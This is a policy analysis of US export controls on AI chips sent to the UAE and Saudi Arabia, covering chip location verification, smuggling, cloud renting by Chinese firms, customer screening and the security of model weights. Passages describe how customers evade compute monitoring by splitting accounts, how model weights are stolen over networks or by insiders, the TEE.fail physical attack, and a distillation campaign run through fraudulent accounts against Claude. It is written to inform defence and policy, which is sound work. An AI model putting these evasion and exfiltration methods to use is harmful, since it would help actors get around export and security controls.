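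On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips.

This could greatly improve on sampling, because software can check every connected chip and leave inspectors to look for the ones that don't respond. But it is unclear how much of the Gulf the requirement covers. Humain and G42's cloud business might count as neoclouds, since both are building businesses around Nvidia chips, but the UAE defense ministry, another approved buyer, is not a cloud company. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang also told the senators some customers and countries might refuse the tool.

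The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so the company can change it or make exceptions. It also gives Nvidia the awkward job of policing its customers. Nvidia could lose future orders if it reported a chip missing from a large data center and BIS stopped further sales. BIS would be in a stronger position if it received the chips' signed replies directly.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress could make verification compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. One sponsor, Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that chips should also be blocked from starting up without a valid license. That would be much more drastic, because a mistake could shut down a lawful data center.

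Under the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by the company and location signals from the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, sees this flexibility as an advantage because inspectors can visit sites that stay offline. But if the department accepted a signed statement from G42, the law would add very little to G42's existing promises.

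Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, admits to having no legal experience but makes two good criticisms of the bill. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so a host might have time to prepare. It also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and 500,000 chips could arrive in that year at the import rate reportedly planned for the UAE.

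The March text covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, with or without a license. That scope is its most important feature for the Gulf. If Congress keeps the wording, it could restore a duty to verify the chips that G42 and the Emirati government now buy without a license.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, but Nvidia has since announced a requirement to use very similar software, which makes the objection hard to sustain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Three companies that develop location technology have also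 endorsed the bill, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, and they would profit if it passed.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the chances of some new restriction, but the final text will determine whether Commerce must do more than collect statements.

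### G42's Common Operating Picture

In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" its own monitoring system, called the Common Operating Picture. The system would provide continuous, verifiable information about whether G42's American chips were in the right place, under the right company's physical control and being used as authorized. It would also give American regulators a regular channel for questions.

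G42 also intends to use cryptography to track how customers use its clusters. It refers to "token-level tracking" but doesn't explain the term. Tokens could mean the fragments of text that a language model processes, in which case the system might measure how much work a model was doing. They could also mean cryptographic credentials attached to a job. The two kinds of tracking would give American officials very different information.

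The announcement described future work, but Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made it sound more definite the next day. He told a House committee that G42 had "agreed to build" the system, Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters, and described it as a voluntary pilot.

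A month later the wording was more cautious. After American and Emirati officials met on March 26, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system as an additional mechanism, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In the same statement, the department said G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the security controls around its American chips, was already operational.

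The security controls were reportedly working in the spring, while the Common Operating Picture was still under discussion. There has been no public sign since then that the Common Operating Picture is in use. The two governments agreed in March to deepen their technical discussions on export controls, but they have not published a specification, test result or starting date for the system. The July rule did not require G42 to finish the system.

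If G42 does build the system, its reliability will depend heavily on who collects the data. A display in Washington showing that all 35,000 chips are in place would be of little use if G42 could decide what it showed. The system would be considerably more trustworthy if American officials sent the challenges, each chip signed its own replies, and inspectors could visit any chip that failed to answer. In its announcement, G42 promises cryptography and verification but does not say who would control them.

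The system would also cover only American chips in G42's own infrastructure, so the Emirati government could buy chips for other buildings and leave them out of the system. Under Hussain's broader plan, the UAE would report on the status of chips shipment by shipment, and future deliveries would depend on compliance. BIS could still have written such terms into G42's licenses when Hussain's study came out in January 2026.

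### How many chips are smuggled

Smuggling usually involves a buyer that looks legitimate, false information about the final customer and at least one stop in another country. No one can count the smuggled chips directly, so estimates are rough. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated from press reports and other indirect evidence that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate of 140,000 is twice the number that the Commerce Department later authorized for G42 and Humain together, though the smuggled chips were mostly older and weaker types.

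The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that is about 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year. The two methods give similar estimates, but neither is precise enough to show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

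Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

- **November 2025:** The Justice Department charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 of the older A100 chips got through.
- **December 2025:** It announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of chips.
- **March 2026:** It charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, as Sputnik recounted from an NBC report.

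If the whole $2.5 billion in the last case had been spent on chips and servers at the same rough price, it would have bought about 60,000 chips. A single large operation can therefore greatly change the total, and estimates that rely on known cases could easily be too low.

None of these three cases, as prosecutors described them, ran through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. But in January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organized smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. The source gave no number for the UAE and did not connect the trade to G42. Martin notes that BIS, in its November 2026 rule, named Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but left out the Gulf states. The omission may reflect a better record, but it may also reflect diplomacy, since BIS had just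 given the UAE a favored status.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang now acknowledges that chips are being smuggled into China. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In December 2026 he told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it.

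He said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This assurance is narrow, because a seller who does not investigate has less reason to suspect anyone. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

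Much of the hearing concerned Southeast Asia. In his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that American investigators suspect of smuggling. Mollman and Feldman report that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news stories. If Nvidia had to learn about a large customer's affiliates from the news, its vetting had a serious gap.

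### BIS's inspectors

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2025, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. These officers check many goods besides AI chips, including aircraft parts and chemicals. BIS can also send staff from the United States and ask embassy employees to help, and it has completed more than 1,000 checks a year worldwide this way.

No public register lists the buildings that hold advanced American chips, so nobody outside government can give an exact ratio of inspectors to sites. Still, the workload for large Gulf data centers looks manageable. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia had 20 such sites between them, inspecting each one four times a year would mean 80 visits. At ten hours of checking per visit, plus travel and paperwork, that might take two or three full-time inspectors. Their cost would be trivial compared with the value of the chips, which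 is more than $1 billion at a single 35,000-chip site.

Small buyers are harder to inspect. A thousand companies with 35 chips each would own as many chips as one such data center, but inspectors would have to find a thousand addresses. Some of the companies might have closed, moved or sold the chips before the inspectors came. Location software would therefore save far more work for these buyers than at a large campus.

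### Large data centers and small resellers

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that people worried about smuggling were overlooking the size of the hardware. Modern AI servers come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and he said an inspector could visit a data center and count them. The argument is good for sites like Stargate UAE. The site is visible from space, American companies are supposed to operate it, and five missing racks would be easy to notice. G42 also has more reason to comply than a reseller does, because it wants to keep buying chips for years, while a reseller can close after one profitable shipment.

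The public cases mostly involve intermediaries and companies that pretended to be the final customer, which fits this view, but they are a biased sample. American prosecutors can charge a dealer in Texas much more easily than they can investigate a company chaired by the national security adviser of a friendly state. An Emirati official who wanted to hide a transfer could also keep inspectors out, which no small reseller can do.

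A state-backed data center is therefore less likely to lose chips through ordinary smuggling, but its government could divert far more of them if it decided to. The government would rarely need to send them to China, because it could transfer them to its own armed forces or rent them to a foreign customer. In either case, a location check would show every chip still in the UAE.

The two kinds of risk occur together when the chips get old. G42 may have tens of thousands of used American chips to dispose of in the early 2030s. They will still be valuable to Chinese buyers if newer ones remain hard to get. G42 will need licenses to sell them to most buyers, but once it breaks up the racks, the chips will be much easier to hide and small dealers will want to buy them. BIS could ask G42 to return or destroy every retired chip and report its serial number.

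## Screening customers and protecting models

A chip can stay in Abu Dhabi for its whole working life, pass every location check and still train models for a company in Beijing. A customer that rents chips to train a model can download the model's weights and run them on whatever chips it has at home. The data center's operator is best placed to notice this kind of use, but only if it knows who its customers are. The operator may also be guarding the weights of an American company's model.

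Renting chips is an obvious choice for a company that needs thousands of them for a few months. Tang and Tran (2026) call it a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China case by case. Chinese companies that rent abroad therefore have the most to gain from the newer Blackwell chips, the kind G42 and Humain are buying.

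### Chinese customers in Australia, Malaysia and Indonesia

Three of the best-documented cases come from the Wall Street Journal. In August 2024 it reported that a small company had installed more than 300 servers with Nvidia H100 chips in a data center in Brisbane, using money from investors in Dubai and the United States. The servers held about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using the servers.

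In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending the data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. It had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as scrutiny increased, it registered a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent.

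The third case involved newer chips. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought them for about $100 million with INF Tech lined up as the customer. The arrangement was apparently legal because an Indonesian company owned the chips and INF Tech only rented them.

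None of these data centers was in the Gulf, and all three deals were small by Gulf standards. The Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy about 15 times as many Blackwell chips as INF Tech rented. Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in Biden's White House, warned after the July 2026 rule that the UAE would become "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). No comparable Emirati case has become public.

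### What American law says about renting

BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. Companies in Southeast Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on this position, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. But if a customer can download controlled technology through the connection, such as a restricted chip design, that counts as an export. Americans who support certain activities may also need permission from BIS or the Treasury, even if no hardware moves.

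According to Mondaq (2026), BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies let "bona fide" data center operators that already had advanced chips keep using them until further notice. That apparently includes Chinese-owned operators outside China, which could continue renting out their machines.

License conditions used to fill most of this gap in the Gulf. Experts Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to restrict the remote users of overseas data centers, because BIS could make the restrictions a condition of exporting the chips. BIS gave up that opportunity with G42 and the Emirati government in July.

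### Whether a cloud customer is an end user

The July rule may contain a substitute for the old conditions. It exempts a shipment from licensing only if the ultimate consignee (the company that receives the chips) "and all end users" are on the approved-buyer list. G42 is on the list, but a Chinese company that rents chips from G42 is not. If renting makes that company an end user, the exemption does not cover chips meant for it, so some limits on Chinese remote use remain.

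Law firms have stressed that the wording is strict. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, tell exporters to check that every end user is listed, "not just the purchaser". Morgan Lewis gives the same advice, and Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) says that a license is still required unless the end user is listed. But none of these briefings discusses cloud customers. The lawyers seem to have been thinking of companies that take possession of the hardware.

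Just Security takes the opposite view, that the limits on Chinese remote use lapsed with the licenses.

Just Security is probably right. According to the Federal Register, the rule takes its definition of an end user from section 748.5 of the export regulations, which describes the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A cloud customer uses a chip but never receives it. The broad reading would also have the absurd result that OpenAI could not serve an Emirati hospital from license-free chips unless BIS had put the hospital on the list. BIS wrote the rule partly to help American companies build data centers in the UAE, and data centers are built to serve customers.

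Tang and Tran report that BIS's licenses for H200 sales to China require exporters to disclose prospective remote users and forbid unauthorized remote access by third parties. These terms also suggest that BIS does not already regard every remote user as an end user, since it would otherwise have less need for them.

The broad reading could still apply in an extreme case. Suppose G42 ordered 10,000 chips for one Chinese tenant, which would control the whole cluster for the chips' useful life. BIS could plausibly argue that the tenant, not G42, was the real end user. An exporter who knew of the plan would be unwise to ship without asking BIS first.

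The answer matters less now that BIS's interim rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has restored part of the old protection. BIS put its new license requirement for data centers with large Chinese customers in Part 744, which still binds approved buyers under the July rule. But the requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese company that rents a modest number of chips from G42 probably still breaks no American rule.

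### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying since 2024 to give BIS clearer authority over renting. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it does for exports. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current one 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the House took up the bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

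Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields wrote on July 30 that the Senate had not yet voted, and no later vote has been reported. Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. But lawmakers moved in July to add three China-focused export measures to the defense bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and this bill does not seem to have been among them.

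The bill's value for the Gulf depends on its definitions. Tang and Tran describe it as covering foreign access to computing hosted in the United States, which would exclude computing hosted in Abu Dhabi. Freshfields describes it more broadly, as covering any foreign person who uses a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. Nvidia's chips remain under US jurisdiction abroad, so that definition would cover a Chinese customer of G42. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

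The bill would also leave BIS to decide which countries, chips and uses to control. If BIS wanted to favor G42, it could exempt G42's customers. The bill would mainly help a later administration that wanted tighter limits, because BIS could regulate customers' access to chips directly instead of relying on rules about chip shipments.

A more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help operators that want to report a customer, but it would not require reports from operators that would rather keep the customer's business.

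### One application, step by step

Suppose a company registered in Dubai, but in fact controlled by a firm in Shenzhen, asks to rent 2,000 of the latest Nvidia chips for six months. It says it will use them to train a customer service assistant for banks.

#### Identity

The operator first asks for a registration certificate, the directors' passports, an address and a bank account. It then checks the names against American lists of restricted parties. A shell company passes easily because its papers are genuine and its directors have done nothing wrong. The Chinese customer in Malaysia had a local company with local directors, so checking names alone would have found little.

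The operator learns more by checking whether the company looks like a real business. It can visit the office, speak to the engineers and ask what they have built before. A company with three employees and no past customers has little use for 2,000 chips.

A reseller is harder to judge. It may have real staff and accounts and a long history, but it rents the computing it buys to others, so the operator verifies the reseller and has no contact with the company that uses the chips.

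#### Ownership

Next the operator asks who owns the applicant, then who owns that owner, until it reaches named people. An offshore holding company can hide those people, because some jurisdictions do not publish who owns a company's shares. A nominee can also hold shares on someone else's behalf. The operator can demand certified records and trace who is really paying, and it should refuse the application if it finds only a post office box and no named owner.

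Even an accurate ownership chart can fail to show who will receive a model. A company wholly owned by an Emirati citizen could have a contract to train a model for a customer in Shenzhen. American rules based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent would not treat that company as Chinese. The operator would have to ask who will receive the finished model and include the answer in its contract with the company, so that it could terminate the contract if the company lied.

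#### Intended workload

A declared purpose is easy to invent, but the operator can check whether the amount of computing fits it. A Blackwell chip in a well-run training cluster performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. Two thousand of them running for six months would perform:

2,000 × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A bank's assistant would normally be built on an existing model and need a small fraction of that computing, so the operator should ask for a better explanation. The applicant could avoid the question by claiming to be building a general model in Arabic, which might take that much computing. A reseller could truthfully say that it does not yet know what its customers will run.

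#### Monitoring during use

Cloud companies already measure use to bill their customers. They can also see how hard the chips are working and how much data passes between them. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady, high rate and constantly exchange results. When a model answers the public's questions, the load usually rises and falls with the time of day. A cloud company can often tell the two apart without reading the customer's data, but it cannot tell a military model from a commercial one this way.

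A customer can evade a limit on large runs by splitting the work among several accounts. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 order by President Biden required American developers to report a training run. A run that size would take 10,000 Blackwell chips about four months, but if it were divided equally among ten accounts, each would use only 10^25 operations. Some of Tang and Tran's experts concluded that the operator might have to set its threshold ten times lower to catch this, which would bring more lawful customers under scrutiny.

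Splitting a training run across separate data centers slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results quickly and links between data centers are slower than links within one. If all ten accounts are in the same building, the operator can notice that supposedly unrelated customers are exchanging data, starting work at the same times or paying from related bank accounts. If the accounts are with different cloud companies, no company sees the whole pattern. But a customer that wants to run a finished model, or use it to produce training data, can divide the work into thousands of small jobs with hardly any loss of efficiency.

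A reseller again defeats the check because its account is expected to be large and busy, and a banned training run inside it may look like the combined work of many small customers.

#### Termination

If the operator discovers the deception, it can cancel the logins within seconds. But the Shenzhen firm will probably have been downloading copies of the weights throughout, since engineers regularly save a training run's progress in case a machine fails. After five months, the firm has most of what it paid for and can finish the training elsewhere, possibly through a new company with new directors.

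The operator should therefore keep its logs, report the case and look for other accounts with the same payment details or software. For large clusters, it would be safer to refuse resellers that do not disclose every customer. The H200 licenses already require exporters to identify and document downstream users, so BIS could have asked the same of G42.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

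G42's answer to these problems is a set of controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. In October 2025, while G42 was still waiting for permission to buy its own Blackwells, Semafor described what are presumably the same controls, relying heavily on G42 for its account.

The company keeps the computers physically separate from other systems in the building, including security cameras and cooling. This is sensible because cooling equipment often has its own network connection and weaker security than the servers, and an attacker who took control of it could otherwise try to reach the customers' data from there.

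G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. The ban keeps out people whom Beijing could pressure through its own laws or through relatives at home. But it is crude, because it excludes loyal people and does nothing about an employee of another nationality who could be bribed. It also covers only staff, and a Chinese customer could use the chips without having an employee in the building. Semafor's account does not include the ownership test for customers or the number G42 has turned away.

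The sites also measure everything that happens inside. G42 says staff can watch for changes in computing use that suggest a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This would work best against a single customer using one large cluster. Split accounts and resellers would cause the same difficulties described above, and G42 has not disclosed how large a run would trigger a warning or whether the warning would reach BIS through its planned Common Operating Picture.

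Some of the claims sound more impressive than they are. The data centers supposedly contain hardware made only by Western nations, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Semafor calls the encryption "military-level" because it meets FIPS 140-2, a standard that civilian American agencies have also used for years. The standard has four levels of strictness, and the description does not specify which one the encryption meets.

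G42 began building secure systems partly to protect Emirati data from foreign governments. Semafor traces the effort to the CLOUD Act and similar Chinese laws on data held abroad. The security is more credible because the UAE wants it for its own reasons, but a system designed to keep American officials away from Emirati data may also keep them from learning who the customers are.

The one reported outside check, audits by Defense Department contractors in 2024, covered data centers that Microsoft operated and took place before G42 had its own large supply of Blackwells. G42 cites BIS approval, and the State Department has described the controls as operational, but neither is a published test result. A useful audit would include inspectors posing as customers, with a shell company and a plausible story, to see whether G42 gave them access.

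### Using a model and holding its weights

American companies can supply a model to the Gulf without sending the weights there. For example, a bank in Riyadh can query a model in a Virginia data center. The developer sees how customers use the model and can close an account. The delay is usually short enough for conversation, but customers may object to sending private records abroad, and some governments forbid it.

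Screening matters for these services too, because a customer can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The weights never left Anthropic's control. The developers' models learned some of Claude's abilities, whereas stealing the weights would have given the developers the whole model.

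If the model runs in Abu Dhabi, its weights have to be there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and could be copied over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

An operator can make stealing a model over the network much slower by limiting outgoing traffic. A million word fragments per second, enough for a very large number of conversations, need only about 30 megabits per second. If a thief could secretly use 1 percent of that capacity, copying a terabyte would take about ten months, by which time the developer might well have replaced the model. The method works less well for models that produce video, and it does not stop someone from physically removing a drive.

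### Encryption, insiders and security levels

Encryption easily protects a model's weights on a disk or moving between buildings. Protecting them while the model is running is much harder, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers to calculate. In 2024 Microsoft had no good solution for this at G42's sites. Nvidia's recent chips offer confidential computing, which keeps the model encrypted outside the processors and lets its owner check what software is running before sending the decryption key. If this works, an administrator in Abu Dhabi can run the machine without being able to read the weights.

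The remaining danger is an attacker with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that prove a machine is running in protected mode. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine appear protected, including one with Nvidia chips. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks, which is a serious limitation in a country whose government can enter the building where the servers are kept.

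Insiders whose jobs give them access to the weights can also take them without breaking any encryption. The usual precautions are to let very few people handle the weights, require two people to approve any copy, and record every attempt to copy them. Keeping the encryption keys in the United States helps too.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, set out five security levels according to the attacker that each should stop:

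| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

A frontier model in the Gulf should have at least level 4 protection, since China's intelligence services have an obvious interest in it. Level 5 would be better for the most capable models, but RAND thought no developer could reach it quickly without government help. In Abu Dhabi, that help would have to come partly from the Emirati government, which might itself want the weights. G42's published controls resemble parts of levels 3 and 4, but nobody outside the company can say which level its sites would meet.

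Now that the Diffusion Rule and G42's license conditions are gone, protecting model weights in the UAE depends mainly on what OpenAI, Microsoft and the other developers demand in their contracts. They would be wise to keep unreleased models at home and send only models whose theft they could tolerate.

### Which models are there, and on what terms

Microsoft appears to have gone furthest. It wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That does not prove that every company's model weights were in the country, because a cloud service can send some requests to data centers elsewhere. Microsoft has also said that, from early 2026, it would process Emirati organizations' requests to its Copilot assistant inside the UAE. That requires having a model in the country, and Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's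 models.

Microsoft's terms for screening customers are in its unpublished security agreement with G42. Under a published term, Anthropic has since September 2025 refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not operate, such as China, wherever those companies are based. A Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Dubai therefore cannot sign up for Claude without breaking Anthropic's terms. The rule is stricter than American law on renting chips, but it depends on the same ownership checks, which a shell company can defeat.

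In August 2025 Humain and the American chip company Groq began offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models from Saudi data centers. Nobody needs to steal these models, because OpenAI has released the weights for anyone to download and use. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced that they would make xAI's Grok available across Saudi Arabia, which may eventually put more valuable weights in the country. The companies have not published security terms for those weights.

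OpenAI's relationship with G42 dates from October 2023, when they agreed to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati finance, energy, health care and public services. G42 was to provide computing for this through Microsoft's cloud. The 2025 agreement on Stargate UAE added a data center that OpenAI would help operate. OpenAI also lets business customers store their ChatGPT data, including records of conversations, in the UAE, though the model that produces the answers can run elsewhere.

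The public announcements about Stargate UAE do not name the models that will run there, set a security level for the model weights, or give American officials a right to inspect how OpenAI protects those weights. If OpenAI serves ChatGPT from the campus, its model weights will be on chips that G42 probably owns.

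## Limits on surveillance, repression and military use

Customer screening is meant to keep outsiders away from American chips, but it does not restrain the host government. The UAE government has been able to buy the chips for itself since July 2026. An agreement between governments, American export law or a company's terms of use could limit what it does with them. The US government has published no such limit for the UAE, and it has given up the export review through which it might have imposed one. The companies forbid some uses, but only on the services they run.

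### Surveillance of critics

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have installed spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on his phone. Police arrested him the next year, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

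Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence employees had helped the UAE hack activists, including Mansoor, as well as journalists and foreign governments. The surveillance company DarkMatter had taken over the operation in 2016. Three of the Americans later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges that included export violations. G42's chief executive once ran a DarkMatter subsidiary. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the popular messaging app ToTok was an Emirati spying tool, and the Associated Press found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. ToTok's founders denied the spying claim.

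American prosecutors accused Saudi Arabia of recruiting two Twitter employees to look up its critics. One allegedly accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 and then fled to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted the other in 2022. Citizen Lab concluded in 2018 that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who was in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi the day after Citizen Lab published its findings.

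Both governments denied a new round of spyware allegations in 2021. Earlier, a UAE minister had acknowledged to Reuters that the country had a "cyber capability". He said it did not target Americans or friendly countries, but his denial did not cover Emiratis like Mansoor.

The two governments did all this without advanced AI chips. With AI, they could process everything they collect instead of the few conversations that analysts have time for. Suppose people in the UAE spend 100 million minutes a day on the phone, or about nine minutes each. One data center chip running a freely available speech model can transcribe very roughly 200 minutes of speech per minute, or 288,000 minutes a day. About 350 chips could transcribe every call in the country. That is 1 percent of the number of chips the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025, so a cap on imports would not prevent it,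 and neither would proof that every chip was still in Abu Dhabi.

### The war in Sudan

The Sudanese army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In January 2025, the US government determined that the RSF had committed genocide and sanctioned seven companies in the UAE that it said the RSF owned.

Drawing on research from Yale University, Zaidan (2026) argues in *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* that the UAE is prolonging the war by giving the RSF advanced drone technology. Zaidan also cites a UN official's figure of more than 1,100 civilians killed by drones in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of all recorded civilian deaths. Both sides fly drones, so the RSF is not responsible for all of these deaths. Some of Zaidan's technical evidence is weak. For example, the article says that Chinese-made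 drones with a range of 250 kilometers could reach Port Sudan from the RSF's airfield at Nyala, but the two are about 1,500 kilometers apart.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 on networks that supply the RSF with fighters, weapons and military technology. It named the UAE among the countries where companies, middlemen and recruiters in these networks operate, according to allAfrica's *La mention des Émirats arabes unis dans un rapport de l'ONU* (2026). That article comes from Sudan's state news agency, which sides with the army, and the finding concerns private parties based in the UAE. The National, an Emirati newspaper, headlined a different finding from the same mission in *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026).

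The UAE rejected the report. It says it has supplied no arms and complies fully with sanctions, according to Ata's *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*. Earlier, in December 2024, the Biden White House told two Democratic members of Congress, Chris Van Hollen and Sara Jacobs, that the UAE had promised not to arm the RSF. A month later, after a briefing from the administration, the two said the UAE was still arming the group.

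No public evidence connects American AI chips to the war, but the record matters because the Emirati armed forces can now buy those chips without a license.

### What the two governments have published

The May 2025 announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, the November 2025 chip authorizations and the July 2026 rule contain no human-rights condition. Their security terms protect American technology from China and other outsiders. The full agreements are not public, so a private clause is possible, but the administration would have had good reason to mention one when members of Congress criticized the deals. Such a clause would also have been out of character for President Trump, who in Riyadh in May 2025 praised the region for developing without Western "lectures on how to live".

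The United States wants the Emirati military to have better technology. The July rule in the Federal Register cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024 and states that easier exports will "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". A ban on military use would conflict with that purpose.

American law already requires foreign buyers of American weapons to get the US government's consent before passing them to anyone else. The UAE would likewise need permission to ship Nvidia servers to Sudan. But an Emirati officer could use chips in Abu Dhabi to pick targets from drone footage and send only the coordinates to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. The July rule does not address this kind of help.

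Britain has a similar problem. In October 2026 it called for a UN expert report on Darfur to be published, and a Sudanese government adviser asked how this was consistent with its continued licensing of military exports to the UAE, according to allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026). The adviser serves one side in the war, but the question is fair and applies at least as much to the United States.

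### The human-rights review in export law

American export law contains a human-rights test, which once applied only to goods on a crime-control list, such as police equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended the test to nearly everything that needs a license. Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls* explains that officials would consider whether the buyer might use an item for censorship, surveillance, detention or excessive force.

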